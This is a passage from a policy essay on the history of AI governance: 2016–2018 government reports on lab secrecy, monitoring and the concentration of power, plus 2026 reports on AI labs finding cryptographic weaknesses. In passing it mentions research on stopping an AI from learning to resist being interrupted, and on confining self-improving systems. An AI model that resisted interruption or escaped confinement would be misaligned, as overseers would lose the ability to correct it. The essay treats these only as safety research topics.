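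VandeHei (2026) gives a similar account in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*. In this account, the private discussions began in the summer and also involved Google. The companies had not broken the encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. Intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work. VandeHei could not establish whether all the companies had paused. Barrett (2026) reports in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* that the NSA disputed the reports on 8 December and said it was not slowing AI.

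The developers gave their own account on 5 December in the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026). While testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and didn't affect the US government's post-quantum standards. They had promptly reported the weaknesses to the government, restricted access to the findings and decided not to publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery, but they announced no pause.

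The companies cited an essay published the day before, *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026). Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, supports careful disclosure when a discovery threatens systems in use, but opposes slowing the research. Cryptographers trust a code because many people have tried and failed to break it. Goldwasser also doubts that mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. The essay names an encryption company she co-founded, but her argument doesn't depend on its products.

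Goldwasser's distinction between hiding a method and halting the research is useful. There is a strong reason to hide the method for now. Publishing it would help attackers immediately, while defenders would need a long time to replace the cryptography on every affected system, because they cannot repair a weakness in the mathematics itself. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish replacing their own by the first half of 2027, and smaller organisations may take much longer. The reason for secrecy weakens as organisations finish, but it never disappears, since a spy who has stored old messages could still decode them.

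The case for a pause is weaker but has some merit. Nobody can steal a method that nobody has developed, and a pause might give defenders about six months if rivals are that far behind. However, two companies separately found weaknesses within months, which suggests that others will too. A pause would also stop friendly researchers from learning which systems most urgently need replacing, or whether the replacements have weaknesses.

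This episode is good evidence that having few developers has advantages. The NSA could quietly approach the three companies involved. If thousands of people had already downloaded an equally capable open-weight model, the agency could not have asked them all to be discreet. But Musk's argument about theft also applies, because the companies' findings were valuable enough to steal.

The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) points out that, besides keeping the method secret, the companies named no affected algorithm, so owners of bitcoin, for example, could not tell whether the weaknesses threatened their money. Official warnings were also confusing. Three federal bodies, including the NSA, stated that they had found no immediate and widespread threat, while a separate NSA notice on the same day called the discoveries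 "a significant threat".

Naming the algorithm might show attackers where to look, so delaying its disclosure is defensible. The companies have a weaker reason to withhold the dates of their discoveries, which would be of little help to an attacker. Without the dates, nobody outside the government and the companies can check the claim that the companies reported the weaknesses promptly.

VandeHei also reports that the US government has rejected or pulled back several models, which he compares to a "secret regulatory regime". He approves of the cooperation over encryption, but doesn't name the models or explain why officials keep this work secret. If the report is right, some officials can see and restrain unreleased models, but the public cannot judge whether they are protecting people from the developers, helping the developers avoid scrutiny, or keeping useful weaknesses for their own spies.

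## What did the White House say about secrecy and concentration in 2016?

In October 2016, when the leading AI laboratories still published much of their research, the White House warned that competition might make them more secretive. The warning is a single sentence on page 24 of *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), a National Science and Technology Council (NSTC) report that surveys the technology and makes recommendations for federal agencies. The NSTC coordinates science policy across the US government. Its subcommittee on machine learning and AI, which wrote the report, had members from 20 departments and agencies, including the NSA.

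### The sentence on page 24

The warning comes in a passage about how the government could keep track of AI. The NSTC wrote that this was still fairly easy because most basic research came from academics and from commercial laboratories that regularly announced and published their findings. "If competition drives commercial labs towards increased secrecy," it added, progress may become harder to monitor and the public may become more worried.

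This passage briefly describes an information asymmetry, its cause and its consequence. The NSTC did not discuss what a laboratory might do with a system it kept to itself.

The secrecy that the passage warned about would have weakened the monitoring methods it recommended. The NSTC suggested surveying AI researchers regularly, running forecasting tournaments in which people bet money on their predictions, and analysing trends in publications and patents. If laboratories publish less, publication counts become misleading, and the researchers who know most may not be free to answer a survey.

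The NSTC also wanted a list of milestones that would show that general AI, a system at least as capable as a person at every kind of mental task, was getting closer. Researchers at its public workshops suggested three sorts:

- success at broad, loosely defined work, such as a robot that does all the routine cleaning in a house as well as a person;
- a single method that can do jobs which previously needed several different ones;
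- the solution of a specific technical problem, above all transfer learning, in which a system that has learned to translate English into Spanish can quickly learn to translate Chinese into French or write poetry in Russian.

Today's language models can do all the language tasks in the last example. But a milestone is useful to a government only if somebody reports reaching it. During the months when only OpenAI's staff had GPT-4, officials could not have learned of it from a list of milestones.

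### Three recommendations without a duty

Three recommendations follow the warning.

| Recommendation | Who should act | What they should do |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | The NSTC subcommittee | Monitor AI, report regularly to senior officials, keep the list of milestones up to date, and consider reporting to the public |
| 11 | The government | Monitor AI in other countries, especially progress towards milestones |
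| 12 | Industry | Keep the government updated on general progress, including whether a milestone is likely soon |

Recommendation 12 comes closest to dealing with secrecy, but it relies on companies to volunteer information. The NSTC proposed no legal duty to report, no capability threshold for reporting, no deadline and no penalty. The recommendation covered only "general progress", so a company could have briefed officials on the field without mentioning its own best system. A company that had become secretive because of competition would also have been the least likely to volunteer information.

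Officials would have needed to understand such updates. The NSTC handled this better, urging agencies to recruit technical experts at senior level and to exchange staff with universities. Those steps would have helped the government judge what it was told, but nothing in the three recommendations would have helped it correct a developer's behaviour.

The NSTC discussed stronger incident reporting and vehicle recalls in its chapter on transport, but did not apply these ideas to AI laboratories. It noted that airlines share incident data across their industry, while carmakers had no comparable system and reported only fatal accidents. It recommended that the Department of Transportation work with companies to share more data, and pointed out that the road safety regulator can recall dangerous vehicles.

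One likely reason is that the NSTC thought the danger began when a system left the laboratory. It described the main safety problem as the move from the "closed world" of the laboratory to the "open world", where unpredictable things happen, and concluded that nobody should deploy a system without good reason to think it safe. That rule works well for the cleaning robot, which cannot endanger the public while it stays in the laboratory, but it offers little protection against the pre-release harms that concerned METR in 2025.

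The NSTC recommended transparency for AI systems that state and local governments used to make important decisions about people, such as bail and parole decisions. Federal agencies were to check that any such systems bought with their grants produced sufficiently transparent results. This might have helped defendants learn more about the software that rated them, but it would not have revealed more about a laboratory's unreleased systems. The NSTC also accepted that a developer could publish enough for the public to assess a system's bias and keep the rest proprietary.

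### Was the omission reasonable?

In 2016 a reporting duty would have had little to cover. AI systems labelled photographs, recommended products and played board games, each within a narrow field. OpenAI was ten months old and had promised to share its work. According to Robohub's *White House releases reports focusing on opportunities and challenges of AI*, companies such as Google and Facebook released code and sometimes revealed their data, although no regulation required it. Five large technology companies had just formed the Partnership on AI to agree on good practice for transparency, but had not yet given specifics.

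The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies how to keep very capable AI safe, called the White House report "very promising" in *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016), mainly because the government had acknowledged the long-term risks of advanced AI and recommended research on them.

The NSTC also had reason to distrust optimistic forecasts. Herbert Simon, an AI pioneer, predicted in 1957 that a computer would beat people at chess within ten years, but it took forty. In a review of 95 predictions made between 1950 and 2012, most were that general AI would arrive within the next 20 years.

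But the evidence in the report was less reassuring than its conclusion. The covering letter calls it "very unlikely" that machines will match people's broad intelligence in the next 20 years (by 2036). Yet the report also cites a survey in which half of the AI researchers gave general AI at least a 50% chance of arriving by 2040. Someone who put the chance at only 5% by 2036 and 50% by 2040 would have to believe there was a 45% chance of it arriving in the four years between. The NSTC called the survey's predictions highly uncertain and preferred what it described as the consensus of private-sector experts, that general AI was at least decades away. The government was therefore relying on industry's forecast to judge how soon it would need to worry about the technology industry was developing.

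The NSTC should also have been less confident in its own forecast. It noted that technology forecasts more than ten years ahead had rarely been more accurate than a coin toss, and that recent progress had surprised the experts. In one well-known image recognition contest, the best system's error rate fell from 26% in 2011 to 3.5% in 2015, below the human rate of 5%.

The NSTC argued that the right policies for the near future were "almost exactly the same" whether or not the fears about superhuman AI were justified. It said the government should deal with present problems of security, privacy and safety, and fund research on later ones. This argument is persuasive for research funding, since better safety methods are useful in either case, but less so for monitoring. If AI stays narrow, a company's unreleased system is an ordinary trade secret, but if AI becomes general, officials need expert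 staff, legal powers and secure ways to examine systems before the companies become secretive.

On page 25, one page after the warning about secrecy, the NSTC wrote that the private sector would be "the main engine of progress on AI". The government had spent about $1.1 billion on unclassified AI research in 2015. Together, the two pages imply, though the NSTC did not say so, that how much the government could see of AI development would depend on whether companies chose to stay open.

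President Obama made a similar assumption in a Wired interview that MIRI quotes. He thought it prudent to look for benchmarks that would show general intelligence "developing on the horizon". If people could see it coming over three or five decades, he said, later generations would be able to "figure it out". That is sensible if people can see it coming, but the sentence on page 24 gave a reason they might not.

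It was reasonable for the NSTC not to propose licences or compulsory tests in 2016, since these would have burdened a young field to prevent harms that no existing system could cause. It is harder to defend the NSTC's failure to name a visible sign of secrecy, such as a leading laboratory withholding important results, and say how officials would respond. Doing so would have imposed almost no burden while laboratories kept publishing. The first clear sign came 28 months later, when OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2. In 2023 the company cited competition, the cause the NSTC had named, as one reason for disclosing so little about GPT-4.

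### What the other two White House reports said about market power

The White House published a research plan alongside the October report, and an economic report in December. Both discussed concentration, though mainly as a problem for progress, customers and workers.

The *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2016) came from NITRD, the federal programme that coordinates government research on computing. It warns that progress would suffer if AI training and testing were possible for "only a few entities that already hold valuable datasets and resources", which is close to what people now mean by capability concentration. It proposes funding resources that everyone could use, including public datasets, testing environments and open-source software, while respecting companies' rights in their own data. The plan sets priorities for federal research funding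 and expressly does not set policy on the research or use of AI, so it could help outsiders catch up but could not require a leading company to disclose anything.

NITRD looked further ahead than the NSTC's recommendations in one respect. It wrote that AI systems might eventually become capable of "recursive self-improvement", rewriting much of their own software, and it called for research on ways to confine a system while people evaluate it. NITRD therefore recognised that a system might be dangerous before release, but it treated this as a research topic, and the NSTC did not turn it into a rule for laboratories.

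*Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy*, which the White House published on 20 December 2016, briefly discusses competition. It explains that start-ups bring new ideas to market and that the threat of new rivals pushes established firms to innovate and cut costs. It says it is "probably too early to assess the role of AI in competition policy", but it describes a hypothetical problem, without proposing a remedy. A large company that already has most of the customer data in its market could use AI to improve its products more than any newcomer could, and so keep newcomers out.

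The economists returned to concentration when they discussed wages. Workers have less bargaining power when fewer firms compete to hire them, and the economists thought AI could make this worse by concentrating markets. Here they did suggest remedies, including a higher minimum wage, more overtime pay and stronger unions. Elsewhere they described Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee's argument that digital markets tend to be "winner-take-most", so a very small group might receive nearly all the gains from AI. They presented the most extreme version, an economy that hardly needs workers, as speculative. The shorter summary on the White House website mentions reduced competition only as one of several other changes that would be hard to separate from the effects of AI.

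The December report considered a company like Alder, the imaginary firm with 80% of the customers, and the NSTC's sentence was about a closed laboratory like Cedar. Neither discussed a company with a large technical lead, few customers and no visitors. The hypothetical case about customer data includes a feedback loop, but a frontier developer can benefit from feedback loops that run through computing power and automated AI research without holding most of the customer data in any market.

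### What the public told the White House

Before writing its report, the White House asked the public for advice. Its Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) published the *Request for Information on Artificial Intelligence* (2016) on 27 June and accepted responses of up to 2,000 words until 22 July. Felten and Lyons (2016), who worked on AI policy at OSTP, announced that it had received 161 responses from individuals, academics, non-profit organisations and companies. Because people chose whether to respond, the responses show which arguments officials received but not how common each opinion was.

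At least three respondents to OSTP's *Request for Information on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) warned that AI could put power in few hands. The bluntest was Parham Sepehri, who gave no affiliation and wrote fewer than 100 words. "Proprietary AI is very dangerous for democracy," Sepehri wrote. Sepehri warned that AI could soon become too much for the government to regulate, and that the law offered no protection against superintelligence in the hands of a few people, who might stop caring about human life. Sepehri asked for rules that put human life above everything else and a law placing AI technology in the public domain.

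Here a member of the public makes nearly the whole modern argument about concentration and governance. The remedy has problems, though. Putting a technology in the public domain ends its owner's exclusive rights, but doesn't by itself make the owner publish the details. A law that did force publication would be open to Bostrom's objections to sharing code.

Chris Nicholson, of the AI company Skymind, expected power and wealth to shift further towards those best able to collect, interpret and act on huge amounts of data. He asked the government to consider a basic income or Danish-style support for people who lose their jobs, to pay for public datasets, and to require transparency in the algorithms that courts and police use. These measures would have softened the effects of concentration, and public datasets might have reduced it a little, but the government would not have learned from them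 what any company was building.

The third warning, included in MIRI's selection of responses about safety and the long term, came from Manuel Beltran of Boeing. Beltran worried about brain emulation, or copying a person's brain into software. In Beltran's view, if only "the smartest, richest, and most powerful people" could copy themselves, they could be in many places at once and extend their influence enormously. Beltran thought this might be worse than a superintelligent machine, because such people are limited, biased and self-serving. The worry resembles the later one about AI-enabled coups, though the technology is different. Beltran wanted society to prepare but suggested no particular law.

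Another respondent, Kris Kitchen of Machine Halo, proposed an "immune system" of billions of friendly AI agents that would find and act against harmful ones. Altman had defended OpenAI with much the same idea seven months earlier.

Several organisations, by contrast, argued against alarm about AI. The Center for Data Innovation urged the government to talk about AI's benefits and dispel fears, FedScoop reported. The US Chamber of Commerce argued that fears of rogue AI rested on a misunderstanding of the technology, though it accepted that people could use AI harmfully. Ryan Hagemann of the Niskanen Center, a think tank, told officials to avoid alarming language about risks that nobody could measure. He cited OpenAI, then purely a non-profit with no need to make money for investors, as evidence that private companies were already thinking responsibly about the future.

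Some of the sceptics still saw a role for government. Stephen Smith wrote for the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence that most AI researchers doubted the prospect of superintelligence, but suggested that the government consider limiting the speed and scale of automated decisions in some settings so that people could still oversee them. Smith illustrated the danger with financial trading, where firms race to make the fastest decisions.

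Many respondents raised more immediate problems. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a group that defends civil liberties online, focused on inequality and on human bias that developers might build into AI systems (CDT, 2016). The NSTC discussed bias at length. It also reported that respondents generally agreed that broad regulation of AI research or practice would be a mistake at that time, and that agencies should adapt existing rules. The NSTC made no recommendation in response to warnings about concentrated power.

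Professional opinion later moved closer to Sepehri's view. By 2023, IEEE-USA, an association of engineers, was asking the government for policies to spread access to data and technology and prevent "the concentration of power in the hands of a few".

### Bill Hibbard and the right to know

Six weeks after the NSTC's report came out, Hibbard (2016), a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, objected in *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI* that its recommendations on openness were far too weak. He argued that they were weak because the report underestimated what AI would do. The NSTC had mentioned that many people compared AI's promise with that of mobile computing. Hibbard thought AI should be compared with the origin of life on Earth and the evolution of the human brain. He suspected that the officials expected a larger impact than they reported but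 did not want to alarm the public.

Hibbard argued that minds have a physical basis, so technology will eventually produce artificial brains as good as human ones, and then better ones. Human brains all have roughly the same intelligence, but he argued that artificial ones will vary as much as buildings and ships do in size. If wealth depends on intelligence, and intelligence depends on the size of the brain a person can afford, the rich will buy more intelligence and use it to become richer. The world would end up with a few very intelligent brains and many lesser ones. Ordinary people would not understand the languages the most intelligent used, and would have no part in the most important policy discussions.

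Hibbard's loop resembles the one that now favours frontier developers, though he says less about what might slow it down, such as how easily followers can copy. Six years before ChatGPT, he also foresaw that the richest data companies would build machines to talk with people as constant companions, and he feared that the machines would manipulate those people.

He proposed that the public should have a right to know "the purpose and means of all advanced AI systems". In his 2002 book *Super-Intelligent Machines*, he had argued that the public should learn about AI and control its development democratically, and he had called for transparency ever since.

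Hibbard accepted as valid the objection that explaining how an AI system works could teach "bad guys" to build a harmful one. The first of his two answers was the Volkswagen scandal, in which the company installed software in its diesel cars that recognised an official emissions test and limited pollution only during the test. To Hibbard this showed that "even good guys" may hide wrongdoing in software that the law protects as a trade secret, so secrecy can also harm people.

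Hibbard's second answer was an effort to find and analyse every powerful AI system, similar to what governments already do at great expense for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons around the world. He expected AI itself to be an excellent tool for this. He also expected companies and armed forces to complain that transparency would weaken them against their rivals. He argued that the government should defend the public's right to know against those complaints, because AI would be a great benefit only if it developed with people's informed consent.

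The Volkswagen case is a better argument for inspection than for publication, because a regulator who could read the company's software in confidence might have found the cheating without anyone else seeing the code. The case also shows, though Hibbard did not draw this lesson, that outsiders can catch a problem when they have access to the product. Researchers found the discrepancy by measuring the cars' exhaust on the road rather than in the official test, which they could do because the cars were on sale. Outsiders cannot test a model this way if it never leaves the company.

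Detection would also work better against large developers than against small groups. Large data centres are hard to hide, so a government could plausibly find everyone able to train a frontier model. But once a method is public, a smaller group may be able to use it on ordinary computers, and detecting a harmful system after someone has built it may come too late. The comparison with weapons is also imperfect, because an inspector can recognise enriched uranium but cannot tell from a building's electricity supply what its software can do.

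Hibbard's two demands also deserve separate treatment, because telling the public that a system exists or what it is for gives a wrongdoer little help, while revealing how it works may help a great deal. He did not define "advanced" or say which authority would enforce the right. But his proposal covered a developer's unreleased systems, which the government's transparency recommendation left out.

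### What happened after January 2017

Obama left office on 20 January 2017, 100 days after the date on the NSTC's report, but the research plan remained in place under his successor. In September 2018, NITRD invited comments on an update to the plan, this time for a new Select Committee on AI. The subcommittee that was supposed to watch for milestones still existed, since NITRD's notice named it.

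On 11 February 2019, President Trump signed an executive order on maintaining American leadership in AI. According to NITRD's *The National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2019), the order directed federal agencies to prioritize AI research and development and to work with companies, universities and allied countries. The updated plan followed in June. It kept most of the 2016 version and added a strategy for expanding partnerships between the government and private companies, according to NSCAI's *Trends in Responses to the RFI* (2020), a paper from the files of a federal commission on AI and national security. The closer work with industry was therefore meant to speed up research rather than to find out what companies were keeping secret.

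Recommendation 10 called for regular reports to senior officials but asked the subcommittee only to consider informing the public. Outsiders can therefore hardly tell whether officials kept watching for milestones for years or stopped immediately.

Recommendation 12 briefly gained legal force seven years later. In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required companies to tell the government when they trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and to share the results of their safety tests. The order added a duty to report and a threshold for reporting, both of which the NSTC had left out. But a president can revoke an earlier president's executive order, and Trump revoked this one in January 2025, on the first day of his second term.

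Three days later Trump ordered a new AI Action Plan. According to NITRD, the plan was meant to "sustain and enhance America's AI dominance" and to keep "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" from hampering private companies. The request for public comments drew 10,068 responses, about 62 times as many as in 2016. In April 2025 the government asked how to rewrite the research plan, which the Biden administration had last updated in 2023. The goal, according to NITRD's *Comments received in Response To Request for Information*, was to make the United States the "unrivaled world leader in AI".

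## What did other governments' first strategies say, from 2016 to 2018?

The UK House of Commons Science and Technology Committee published *Robotics and artificial intelligence* (2016) on 12 October 2016, the same day the White House published its report. The European Parliament passed a resolution, *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), in February 2017. China's State Council, the country's cabinet, issued its *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* that July. In March 2018, the mathematician and politician Cédric Villani gave the French government *For a Meaningful Artificial Intelligence*, and in April the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence published *AI in the UK* (2018).

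Only the Chinese plan was government policy. Villani was an adviser, and the two British committees could make recommendations, which the government had to answer but could reject. The European Parliament was asking the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, to propose legislation.

| Document | Does it mention concentration? | Of what? | Does it mention secrecy? | What does it propose? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
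| House of Commons Science and Technology Committee, October 2016 | As inequality among workers | Income | It asks for AI decisions that people can understand | A standing commission on AI |
| European Parliament, February 2017 | Yes, in one sentence | Wealth and influence | Indirectly, through access to source code | Liability rules, a register of robots, an EU agency |
| China's plan, July 2017 | As an ambition | Industry and talent, in China | It calls for supervision of algorithm design | World leadership by 2030 |
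| Villani report, March 2018 | Yes | Data, talent and computing power | It asks for audits of opaque algorithms | Shared data, public computing power, better pay for researchers |
| House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, April 2018 | Yes, at length | Data and market power | It objects to unexplained decisions and unannounced uses of AI | A review of data monopolies, data sharing, money for start-ups |

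Most of these politicians and advisers saw concentration as a matter of data, markets or national standing. They seldom considered that a company might have a system much more capable than any the public had seen.

### What British MPs could see in 2016

The Commons committee began its inquiry after the government failed to produce a short statement of the evidence behind its AI policy. The MPs collected 67 written submissions, questioned 12 witnesses and visited Google DeepMind in London. They concluded that AI was still "narrow and specific". DeepMind's AlphaGo had just beaten a champion at the board game Go but could not yet do anything else.

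The companies also seemed open about their safety work. The committee gave two examples from June 2016, in a passage quoted by the Future of Humanity Institute, then a research group at Oxford. DeepMind was reportedly working with Oxford academics on a "kill switch", which would let people interrupt an AI system without the system learning to prevent it. Researchers from Google, OpenAI and two American universities had also published a paper on possible safety problems. Because MPs could read such research and visit the laboratory, they had little reason to ask what the companies were not showing them.

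Their economic worries were about workers. The consultancy Deloitte told them that British jobs paying £30,000 or less were five times more vulnerable to automation than those paying £100,000 or more. Michael Osborne, an Oxford researcher, feared the new jobs might pay too little to make up for the old ones.

The MPs proposed a standing Commission on Artificial Intelligence that would identify principles for developing and using AI, advise the government and encourage public discussion. This remit gave it no power to inspect laboratories without their consent. The committee knew that policymakers often understand a technology too late to influence it, and hoped its inquiry would be "soon enough to be productive and late enough to be relevant". A commission that relied on published research and invitations would have found it hard to time its work that well once companies began to publish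 less.

### A vacuum for companies to fill

In *Artificial Intelligence and the 'Good Society'*, Cath, Wachter and colleagues (2017) compared the MPs' report with the White House's and a May 2016 draft of the European resolution. They asked what sort of society each group of officials wanted AI to help create, and who was responsible for creating it. They found that all three made sensible proposals on jobs, bias and safety, but lacked an overarching political vision or long-term strategy.

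Without one, Cath and colleagues warned, companies and sometimes academics would continue to "fill the vacuum" by deciding in practice what counted as a good use of AI. They called this understandable, because corporate research was driving the technology and companies had led the discussion for a decade, but unacceptable, because companies lack the political accountability and long-term planning needed to share the benefits fairly. They suspected that even the popular recommendation to teach engineers ethics could help governments pass their responsibility to the private sector.

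Cath and colleagues acknowledged that the three reports may not have been intended to produce a grand vision. A parliamentary committee can hardly write a national strategy by itself. But their criticism helps explain why officials paid so little attention to secrecy, because a government that has not decided what it wants from AI in ten years' time has no particular reason to work out what it will need to know by then.

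Their own remedy was an independent international council on AI and data ethics that would bring together governments, companies, researchers and civil society. They wanted governments to organise it because voters can hold governments to account. The council could have debated the purposes of AI, but its members would have known about a company's unreleased systems only if the company chose to tell them.

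### The European Parliament's warning about a minority

The European Parliament gave the broadest warning about power. In a recital, a paragraph giving reasons for a resolution, it said that robots could concentrate wealth and influence "in the hands of a minority". The warning is broad because influence can include political power, and because the wording covers anyone who gains influence, whether or not they hold much data or dominate a market.

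The drafting history suggests that the members were thinking mainly about jobs and taxes. Parltrack (2016), a website that follows the Parliament's work, has an earlier version of the text, which says that if robots took over much human work and taxes stayed as they were, social security might become unaffordable and wealth and influence more unequal. According to Cath and colleagues, the draft also raised the possibility of a new tax and would have made businesses disclose how much they saved in social security contributions by automating. The adopted resolution contains neither idea. It kept the recital about a minority, but none of its 68 numbered paragraphs proposes a remedy aimed at concentrated wealth or influence.

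Some of the Parliament's other proposals did concern information that companies keep to themselves:

- Makers of vital medical devices would give their designs and source code to independent bodies, which could maintain the devices if the maker stopped doing so. The members compared this to publishers depositing books in a national library.
- Investigators would have access to a robot's source code, input data and construction details after an accident.
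- Robotics engineers would promptly disclose anything that might endanger the public or the environment.

The proposals for medical devices and accidents apply once a robot is in use, but the rule for engineers comes from a code of conduct covering all robotics research and development. It would have required an engineer who found a dangerous fault in an unreleased robot to report it. This rule is the best counterexample to the claim that early policymakers ignored danger inside the laboratory.

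The code's reporting provision was limited because the code was voluntary and didn't name anyone to receive the report. The code also applied only to robotics. The European Parliament wanted an EU register of advanced robots, but its proposed definition of a smart robot required some physical form. A language model on a company's servers would probably not have qualified, even though the members accepted in a recital that AI might eventually surpass human intellectual capacity.

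### Whose companies would lead?

For European politicians, concentration also meant that the leading companies were based elsewhere. The House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence cited a Goldman Sachs estimate that between early 2012 and mid-2016 the United States invested about $18.2 billion in AI, China $2.6 billion and the United Kingdom $850 million. The United Kingdom ranked third in the world, but the American figure was about 21 times as large.

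The Lords committee noted that China's leaders had committed to lead the world in AI by 2030 and to build an AI industry worth $150 billion. It added that several commentators saw the influence of the Obama administration's plans in China's strategy. The Chinese plan aims to cultivate large, successful AI companies, so concentration in Chinese companies is part of its purpose.

Yet the plan called for closer supervision of AI development than anything the White House recommended in 2016. Officials were to oversee the whole process, from the design of algorithms through product development to use. This was a statement of intent, with little detail about who would inspect what. The state would also be supervising companies it was promoting. Such a state might learn a great deal about unreleased systems without the public learning anything, much as American officials may have done more recently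 if reports of a "secret regulatory regime" are right.

Villani feared that France and the rest of Europe would come to depend on American and Chinese companies. He acknowledged that the technology giants had far more data and proposed that companies and public bodies pool more of theirs. He thought the state could, in some cases, require a company to open data of public interest. He also wanted a supercomputer for French AI research and better pay for young researchers, whom the large companies could easily hire away. Of the five documents, his gives the broadest account of what a developer needs, covering computing power and talent as well as data.

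On secrecy, Villani wanted to open the "black box" of algorithms whose decisions nobody can explain. He suggested a body of certified public experts who could audit algorithms and databases, if necessary by testing them. He wanted these auditors mainly to protect people from unfair decisions. They could in principle have examined an unreleased model too, but a model that nobody outside the company uses has not yet made any decisions about the public.

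A government that wants national champions has a reason to inspect them lightly. Officials may see a rule that slows a domestic laboratory as help for a foreign one, and they may prefer to spend money on data and supercomputers, because companies do not object to receiving them.

### The Lords and the "data monopoly"

The Lords inquiry was the most thorough of the European ones. Over nine months, its members received 223 pieces of written evidence and questioned 57 witnesses, according to The National's *UK warns of tech majors' control of AI*. Many witnesses said a few companies, such as Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Facebook and Tencent, were collecting so much data that smaller companies and public bodies could hardly compete.

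The committee explained the advantage as a "data network effect". An ordinary network effect makes a telephone system more useful as more people buy telephones. With machine learning, a company can use its customers' data to improve its product. The better product attracts more customers, who supply more data for further improvements. People in the industry called the resulting barrier to competitors a "data moat".

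A newcomer struggles to start this process because it needs data to build a good product and a good product to attract the customers who would supply the data. Buying or making the data is expensive. At its peak, the project to build ImageNet, a collection of about 14 million labelled pictures used to train image recognition systems, employed 48,940 people in 167 countries. Public bodies had valuable data too, but many NHS records were still on paper. Dr Mike Lynch, a witness, objected to giving such data away to companies that might later hold the health service "to ransom" when selling it the finished systems.

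Ordnance Survey, the national mapping agency, told the committee that it had plenty of labelled data on land, buildings and roads, but that a lack of processing power was one of its main difficulties in developing AI.

Business witnesses disputed the idea of a data monopoly. The Confederation of British Industry (CBI), a business lobby, argued that data is not a finite resource, since one organisation can use a dataset without preventing another from using it. It also argued that raw data had no intrinsic value and that companies created the value through their skill in processing it, so those that had paid to build and protect datasets were entitled to a return. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, added that customers who give their data to one company can give the same data to another. IBM thought that competition authorities could deal with any abuse after it happened.

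Data can be copied, as both the CBI and the committee said, but a company can still refuse to share its copy. A customer can give a rival company only their own details, not the records of a billion other people's searches. Dr Mercedes Bunz, a media scholar, welcomed the new European right to take one's personal data to another company, but did not think that individuals moving their own data would give a new company a dataset large enough to build on.

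The committee sided with the critics of the large companies. It wrote that the "increasing consolidation of power and influence by a select few" could damage Britain's AI start-ups. It urged the government and the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces competition law, to "review proactively the use and potential monopolisation of data" by big technology companies. In its summary, it said more broadly that companies controlling vast quantities of data "must be prevented from becoming overly powerful". But the specific harm it named was to start-ups, and it did not ask whether these companies might become too capable or too secretive for the government to control.

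By transparency, the committee mostly meant whether people can understand an AI system's decisions. It thought nobody should deploy a system that could substantially affect someone's life unless the system could fully explain its decisions. This is a different problem from secrecy, because a company may understand its model perfectly and tell nobody that it exists. The committee also wanted industry to tell consumers when AI made important decisions about them, but this was to be voluntary and would not have covered a company's use of AI in its own research.

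They chose these priorities because, after discussing machines far more intelligent than people, they had decided that the real risks were "far more mundane, yet still pressing". They saw no need yet for regulation specific to AI, and preferred to let existing regulators handle AI in their own fields.

### How critics and the government replied

Parliament's announcement, *UK can lead the way on ethical AI, says Lords Committee* (2018), presented the inquiry as good news about Britain's prospects, while The National put the warning about the big companies in its headline.

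Free-market critics disagreed with this warning. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *AI in the UK* called "monopolization" a grave misuse of the word, since the committee had named seven companies, each with its own data. The committee had partly anticipated this objection by noting that the market was closer to an oligopoly. Seven companies can also each dominate a different market. If one dominates search and another dominates online shopping, someone unhappy with the search engine still has no large alternative.

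The Competitive Enterprise Institute's other argument, that using data well matters more than having a lot of it, is better. Google overtook earlier search engines that had more users and more data because it had a better product, which it kept improving by "learning by doing". The institute also warned that rules on explaining decisions and auditing data would burden small companies most and so entrench the large ones. That is plausible for a rule that costs every company the same amount, but lawmakers can exempt small companies. The committee's main proposal on data monopolies, a review by the CMA, would have placed no new duties on start-ups.

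In its June 2018 *Government response to House of Lords Artificial Intelligence Select Committee’s Report*, the UK government agreed that start-ups should not fall behind because they lacked the bargaining power to obtain data. It hoped that "data trusts", agreements under which organisations share data on fixed terms, would let small companies pool their resources. It also thought that conditions on the use of public data might be important for avoiding "data monopolies".

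The ministers responded warmly to the committee's request for a proactive review but did not commit the UK government or the CMA to carrying it out. They said the CMA had already made digital markets a priority for the year and was setting up a team of data scientists, computer experts and economists. The government was separately consulting on whether competition law suited digital markets. The CMA was "actively exploring where it can be of most value".

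The government also declined to reserve part of a £2.5 billion investment fund for growing AI companies. The committee had wanted this so that the companies would not have to look abroad for money, but the fund was open to every industry and the government would not favour one. The peers had heard that British start-ups often sold themselves to foreign companies too early. Google had bought DeepMind, the most famous example, for a reported sum of up to £650 million.

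The House of Lords debated the committee's findings on 19 November 2018, seven months after publication. According to Hansard (2018), the official record of debates, the committee's chairman, Lord Clement-Jones, praised his members' "high degree of unanimity". The members had agreed on a warning, which the government accepted in principle and answered mostly with existing plans.

### Was data the right thing to worry about?

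The peers identified many of the right companies. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, four of the five American companies that now own most of the world's AI computing power, were on the list of data giants that a witness gave the committee in 2017 or 2018.

But the large companies' hold on data did not keep every competitor out. OpenAI and Anthropic, which did not exist when the committee reported, became leading developers without owning a search engine or a social network. They trained their early models largely on text that anyone could collect from the internet. This supports the critics' argument that skill matters more than a private store of customer data, although data remains valuable and Google is still among the leaders. The critics were too optimistic about newcomers' independence, however. Newcomers needed billions of dollars' worth of chips, so they usually needed one of the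 large technology companies to invest in them or rent them computing power. Ordnance Survey's complaint about processing power proved more accurate than much of the evidence about data.

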